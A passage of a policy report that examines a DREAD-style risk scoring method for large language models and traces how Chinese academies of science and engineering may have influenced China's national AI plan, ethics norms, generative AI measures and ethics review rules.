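| Reproducibility | 7 | Errors recurred across a systematic test |
| Exploitability | 8 | Any patient could trigger them with an ordinary question |
| Affected users | 9 | People worldwide look up medicines online |
| Discoverability | 6 | Patients could not easily spot the errors |

Experts compared the measures in pairs to set their weights. They considered damage one and a half times as important as the number of affected users, for example, which produces weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The two formulas, with the drug scores filled in, are:

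Impact = 0.6 × damage + 0.4 × affected users = 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 9 = 9

Probability = 0.4 × reproducibility + 0.4 × exploitability + 0.2 × discoverability = 0.4 × 7 + 0.4 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.2

A grid then converts the two results into a risk level.

| | Frequent (above 7) | Possible (above 3, up to 7) | Occasional (1 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious impact (above 7) | High | High | Medium |
| Moderate impact (above 3, up to 7) | Medium | Medium | Low |
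| Minor impact (1 to 3) | Low | Low | Low |

The drug advice is therefore a high risk. A probability score of 4 would have given the same level, so the result does not depend on a precise estimate of probability.

The grid also never rates a risk as high if its impact is 7 or less, however often it occurs. Suppose a chatbot gives slightly poor financial advice to almost all its users, and this risk scores 5 for damage and 9 for affected users. Its impact is 6.6, so it stays at medium even if it happens every day. Small losses to millions of people could add up to more than a rare disaster, but the method cannot count them.

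Discoverability is also a problem, because a flaw scores higher if ordinary use exposes it easily. This makes sense for attacks, since an obvious weakness invites them. But false medical advice is more dangerous when patients cannot notice the error, and it then gets a lower score. The paper's discussion treats hidden errors as a reason for a higher impact rating, although discoverability does not appear in the impact formula.

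The ratings of the 28 risk types do not always follow from the formulas either. The paper describes privacy leaks as hard to reproduce or exploit. If a leak of medical records scored 9 for damage, 5 for affected users and 2 on everything else, its impact would be 7.4 and its probability 2, which would make it a medium risk. The paper's table rates such leaks as high risk. That may well be sensible, but the table shows no scores, so a regulator could not reproduce the rating.

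The scale excludes catastrophic risks. Jia and colleagues reason that today's LLMs operate in controlled settings with predictable effects, and that catastrophes need separate expert assessment. This exclusion makes the method manageable for ordinary products, but a low or medium rating does not rule out the loss of control that worried the strong-AI team.

The recommended controls are stricter for riskier uses. A medical or legal system would have to check its answers against authoritative sources in real time, a news service would show sources and confidence levels, and both would be optional for a creative writing tool. LLMs that can take actions through other software would need several layers of defence. The recommendations also include a dedicated AI law that assigns liability, independent safety bodies inside companies with high-risk products, and a national platform that supplies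 content filters, risk detection and compliance audits. A shared platform would help small companies, but any fault in its filters could affect every company that used them.

### Whether anyone checks the answer

DREAD has no separate measure of whether people check what an LLM tells them, even though the drug errors would do less harm if a pharmacist reviewed each answer. A later study by Li, Qi and Fang, *Construction of Safety Risk Assessment Framework for Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems*, addresses this gap. It was also funded by CAE project 2025-XZ-08.

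They borrow from ecology, where the harm from a pollutant depends on the substance, how much of it reaches living things, and how well the ecosystem recovers. For generative AI, the counterparts are how faithful the output is, how widely people use and trust the system, and how well the government can regulate it. Faithfulness includes accurate recall, sound reasoning and neutral language. Trust covers how much work people hand over to the system and how carefully they check the results.

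The paper applies this to AI that assists doctors. Official approval is still limited, but the paper suggests that many doctors already use general chatbots for records, literature searches and even diagnosis, with no quality control. A count of approved products would miss this use. As doctors get used to fluent answers, they may check them less, so the risk could grow even while the model improves.

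Li and colleagues present the medical case as a theoretical exercise without systematic data. They have not tested their indicators on a large scale or settled how to weight them, so the framework cannot yet produce a rating. Unlike the DREAD method, though, it covers the regulator as well as the technology. They judge China's capacity to govern clinical AI to be medium. They find that the medical device regulators have clear legal powers but lack the staff and technical skill to keep up with generative AI. They also find that doctors and patients have few ways to take part, and that no clear rules cover patient consent or liability when AI contributes to a medical accident.

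## How academy advice reached national AI rules

Since 2017 the Chinese state has issued a national AI plan, two sets of ethical guidance, rules for generative AI and rules for ethics review. Four kinds of evidence could connect one of these documents to CAS or CAE. First, an academician or a member of academy staff may have belonged to the body that wrote the document, or the academy may have signed it. Second, officials may have acknowledged the academy's advice. Third, the document may repeat distinctive wording from an academy study. Fourth, an academy study may merely have preceded the document.

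Timing alone is weak evidence that an academy influenced a rule, because a study and a rule can both respond to the same event. Matching text is stronger evidence, but academicians often repeat the state's language, so it matters who borrowed from whom. A signature shows that an academy accepted responsibility for a rule, not that it came up with the idea. Because much academy advice is confidential, an academy may have influenced a rule even when there is no public evidence of it.

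### CAE's AI 2.0 project and the 2017 plan

The computer scientist Pan Yunhe, a CAE academician, led the academy's study of what he called AI 2.0. He argued in 2016 that earlier AI projects had failed because they did not suit the information environment of their time. Japan, for example, had spent 850 million dollars on a "fifth-generation" computer by 1992 without solving the main technical problems. The American Cyc project tried to enter common sense into a computer by hand, but search engines and big data overtook it. Phones, sensors and the internet had since changed the environment, so Pan recommended five new directions for research.

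The State Council released its New Generation AI Development Plan on 20 July 2017, aiming to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. DigiChina's English *Full Translation* (2017) lists eight areas of basic theory, which compare with Pan's directions as follows.

| Pan's direction (2016) | Basic theory in the 2017 plan |
|---|---|
| Big-data-based intelligence: turning data into knowledge, and knowledge into intelligent behaviour | Big data intelligence: going from data to knowledge, and from knowledge to decisions |
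| Cross-media intelligence: learning and reasoning across language, images and sound | Cross-media sensing and computing: machines that see, listen and learn across media |
| Human-machine hybrid-augmented intelligence: people and machines solving problems together | Hybrid and enhanced intelligence: systems that keep a human "in the loop" |
| Internet crowd intelligence: organising large online groups so that they learn and work together | Swarm intelligence: how groups organise, learn and respond to incentives |
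| Autonomous-intelligence systems: unmanned vehicles, robots and smart factories | Autonomous coordination and control: unmanned systems that sense, cooperate and decide |
| No separate direction | High-level machine learning |
| No separate direction | Brain-inspired computing |
| No separate direction | Quantum computing for AI |

Pan's five directions are the first five items in the plan's list, and they appear again in its targets for 2020. Any AI plan written in 2017 would have covered big data and self-driving vehicles, but "cross-media" intelligence was a much less obvious choice, and Pan attributed the idea to Chinese scientists. The plan does not credit CAE where it sets out its research programme, so the evidence for a connection is the matching text and timing. The match is specific enough to make coincidence unlikely. Pan may still have been writing up ideas that he and officials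 had already discussed, in which case CAE helped to develop the list but was not its only source.

The three additions suggest that other advisers also influenced the plan. Pan was sceptical about copying living things. He noted that most robots modelled on animals had failed in practice, and that the US military was turning from a four-legged "mechanical mule" back to unmanned vehicles. The plan nevertheless gives brain-inspired computing a prominent place.

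None of the five directions in Pan's outline concerned ethics, and he mentioned famous scientists' warnings about human extinction only to show how much attention AI was getting. He thought machines were unlikely to surpass people in general intelligence within 60 years, which may explain why he did not discuss losing control of them. He came closest to discussing governance at the end, when he called for scientists and think tanks in different countries to cooperate on developing AI appropriately.

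The State Council's plan went much further than Pan's list and includes measures that the list cannot explain. It calls for research on civil and criminal liability, a code of conduct for people who design AI products, and a system for tracing responsibility when something goes wrong. It also sets deadlines of 2020 for the first ethical norms in some areas and 2025 for initial laws and safety assessments.

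These deadlines make it harder to tell whether the academies influenced later documents. The plan put its implementation office inside the Ministry of Science and Technology, so the ministry had to produce ethical norms whether or not an academician asked for them. The plan also created an AI Strategy Advisory Committee to assess major policy decisions, but the clause creating it does not list members or reserve seats for the academies.

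### Lectures to the leadership

In autumn 2018 Tan Tieniu, then deputy secretary-general of CAS, lectured on AI to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which passes many of China's laws. According to the translation in *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (Tan, 2018), most of the lecture covered the history of AI, its prospects and China's position. He warned of a bubble, and said that some local governments and investors had rushed into AI without understanding its limits. He counted 248 high-quality Chinese papers on leading topics, compared with 1,325 from the United States.

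Tan told the legislators that China's AI laws and risk management lagged behind its technology, and that the gap could hold the industry back. He wanted more research on legislation and on AI's effects on jobs, privacy, ethics and national security. Tan, a senior CAS official, had direct access to lawmakers through the lecture three years before his CAS study of AI ethics appeared.

It is harder to show that Tan changed their plans. His call for a "robust, open, and transparent AI supervision system" repeated state policy, since the 2017 plan had already asked for an "open and transparent" one. His audience may still have learned which parts of a long plan an expert considered urgent. Jia Yan's team at CAE was still recommending a dedicated AI law in 2026, so the lecture did not quickly lead to one.

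Gao Wen and Zheng Nanning, whom Pan had thanked for conversations about AI 2.0, reportedly taught study sessions on AI for the Politburo, one of the Party's highest bodies, Gao in 2018 and Zheng in 2025. It is not clear from these invitations which advice the leaders accepted, and the 2018 session came too late to affect the 2017 plan.

### The principles of 2019 and the norms of 2021

According to Wu, Huang and Gong's *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China* (2020), the Ministry of Science and Technology set up the National Governance Committee in 2019, and the committee had published its principles for "responsible AI" by mid-June. CAE had launched its project on AI safety only that March, and the project's papers came out two years later, too late to shape the principles. People working on the project could still have spoken to the drafters.

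The committee's chair is Xue Lan, a professor at Tsinghua University who studies public policy, innovation and crisis management. His Tsinghua profile also describes him as a counsellor to the State Council, but does not list membership of CAS or CAE. The Singapore Conference on AI's *Yi Zeng* (2025) describes another member, Zeng Yi, as a professor at the CAS Institute of Automation, but does not call him an academician. Zeng's seat brings CAS expertise to the committee, but does not show that the Academic Divisions approved or even discussed the text.

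Matching text is of little use for tracing where general principles came from. Zeng and two colleagues had already compared more than 20 proposals for AI ethics, and Wu and colleagues report that the themes of privacy, safety, transparency, accountability and fairness kept recurring. A government document that endorses fairness could therefore have taken the idea from many sources. The technology company Tencent had published its own principles in 2018, that AI should be available, reliable, comprehensible and controllable. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which is separate from both national academies, published its principles in May 2019.

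On 25 September 2021 the National Governance Committee released its *Ethical Norms for New Generation AI*. These apply the 2019 principles in more detail to people who manage, develop, supply or use AI. The norms contain six basic requirements and 18 specific ones, according to the announcement, which Sun Yat-sen University (2024) reprinted. The basic requirements are to improve human welfare, promote fairness, protect privacy, keep AI controllable and trustworthy, strengthen responsibility, and raise ethical literacy.

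Under the science ministry's text of the norms, people have the right to refuse an AI service, leave an interaction at any time and stop an AI system's operation. Humans are ultimately responsible, and suppliers should offer alternatives to vulnerable groups where necessary. A bank that uses a chatbot for customer service should therefore let customers decline it, and might need to keep a telephone line for those who can't use it. But these are ethical norms, so a customer who wanted compensation would need to rely on a separate law.

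The CAE papers appeared in June 2021, about three months before the norms. That is a short time for a journal article to influence a text that went through research, drafting and consultation, although CAE could have sent its advice to officials earlier. The papers' content adds little evidence of influence. The most distinctive proposals in CAE's paper on ethics regulation, regulatory sandboxes and a three-stage order for ethics work, are not among the norms' six basic requirements. Under the norms, officials should practise "agile governance", continually adjusting their methods as AI develops. CAE's team also wanted flexible regulation, but a committee chaired by a scholar of public policy might have favoured it anyway.

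There is clearer evidence that the 2019 principles influenced the CAS study than the reverse, because the study cites them in support of its own approach. However, the study's grant number dates from 2018, so private advice could have been given before the principles were issued.

### The Generative AI Measures

The Generative AI Measures of July 2023 followed a series of rules on online services. The first, on recommendation algorithms, took effect in March 2022. Another, on "deep synthesis" (artificially generated text, voices and images), followed in January 2023. Both require services that can influence or mobilise public opinion to register their algorithms with the state, according to Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026) of the law firm Han Kun. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, therefore had a model to build on before ChatGPT made generative AI urgent.

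The regulator's April 2023 draft of the Generative AI Measures would have required providers to guarantee that their training data were true, accurate, objective and diverse. Under the July text, they must take effective steps to improve the data in these respects. The July text also exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. Both changes served the interests of companies and of academicians who ran AI laboratories, so the changes alone do not show who asked for them.

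Seven central bodies issued the final text. They included the ministries of science and education, but neither academy. Attributing a change to CAS or CAE would require a dated submission from the academy or an official's account of its advice.

### The ethics review measures

In September 2023, both academies were among ten bodies that issued national measures on ethics review in science and technology, with the approval of the Party's Central Science and Technology Commission, according to the science ministry's notice (2023). The measures cover far more than AI.

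The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology led the work on a version for AI. It published a draft on 7 August 2025 and accepted comments until 22 September, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China* (2025). *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026), a translation by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, names CAS but not CAE among the draft's eleven authors. The final version is dated 20 March 2026 and became public in early April. It had ten issuing bodies, according to SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* (2026). The education ministry had joined, while the culture ministry and the financial regulator had dropped out. CAS remained an issuer, again without CAE.

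Suppose a university team wants to build a headset that detects and changes its wearer's mood. Under the final measures, the team applies to the university's AI ethics committee and submits its technical plan, data sources and a risk assessment. At least five members must attend the review meeting, including experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. The committee normally has 30 days to decide.

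The headset would probably need a second check by outside experts. In an official explanation, China Electronics News (2026) lists three high-risk classes that need one: human-machine systems that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health; systems that can mobilise public opinion or guide social attitudes; and highly autonomous decision systems where safety or health is at risk. The experts examine the committee's preliminary opinion, and the committee bases its final decision on their findings. The committee must then generally review the project at least every six months, instead of the twelve months allowed for ordinary projects.

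The public can compare the draft with the final text, which Geopolitechs translated in *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026). The final text adds privacy as a principle and as a subject of review. It also forbids ethics service centres, which review projects for organisations without a capable committee, from re-examining projects they have already reviewed. But the draft told applicants to assess the risks of misuse and abuse, while the final text mentions only the technology's expected applications. Under the final wording, the mood headset's developers would have to consider its effect on patients, but it is less clear that they would have to consider an employer using it to manipulate staff.

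The published texts do not attribute these changes to any of the issuing bodies. CAS could have proposed the privacy clause, but so could the internet regulator or someone who answered the consultation.

CAS's signature also has an administrative explanation. The measures make each department responsible for supervising ethics review within its own system, and CAS runs many research institutes that the measures cover. The industry ministry would therefore need its cooperation even if no academician had offered advice. CAE has no comparable laboratories, which could explain why it did not sign, although it did sign the general measures in 2023. Better evidence of influence would be the names of the drafters, or a record of advice from the AI panel of the national science and technology ethics committee.

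The measures are in force on a trial basis. In May 2026 the industry ministry began a pilot in provincial-level regions that have national zones for AI innovation, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). The pilot's tasks include finding practical ways to run the ethics reviews.

### Academies, ministries and companies

One argument for the academies' influence is that CAE helped choose the 2017 plan's research priorities. This may have affected which technologies the state supported, and therefore which ones regulators later had to deal with. Academicians and CAS staff also had access to policymakers at several points, including Tan's lecture and Zeng's committee seat. Much of their advice went through confidential reports, so the public record may understate the academies' role.

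But companies can also speak to officials privately, and ministries do not publish most of their internal debates. Secrecy is therefore a reason to think the academies had more influence than companies or ministries only if academy advice is more likely to stay hidden.

Ministries also have powers that an adviser lacks. The industry and science ministries draw up the list of AI projects that need expert re-examination, and the industry ministry, with other departments, interprets the measures. An AI service is exempt from re-examination if it already goes through another official approval process that covers ethics, such as the ones for generative AI or recommendation algorithms.

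Legal drafting also matters, because even if an academician persuades officials that AI should be "controllable", a lawyer still has to connect that word to a duty and a sanction. The AI ethics measures set no separate penalties, as SESEC notes, and rely on existing laws on cybersecurity, data, personal information and scientific progress, which determine much of what happens to a company that breaks the rules.

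Companies can formally influence AI rules through technical standards. The industry ministry's AI standards committee has 41 members, including managers from Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, and covers model evaluation, datasets and risk management, according to TechNode's *China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology establishes AI Standardization Technical Committee* (2024). Academics also sit on the committee. One criterion in the ethics measures is whether developers have used effective technical means to make a system explainable, but the measures do not specify a test. If the committee writes one, its members will help decide how much a developer has to explain.
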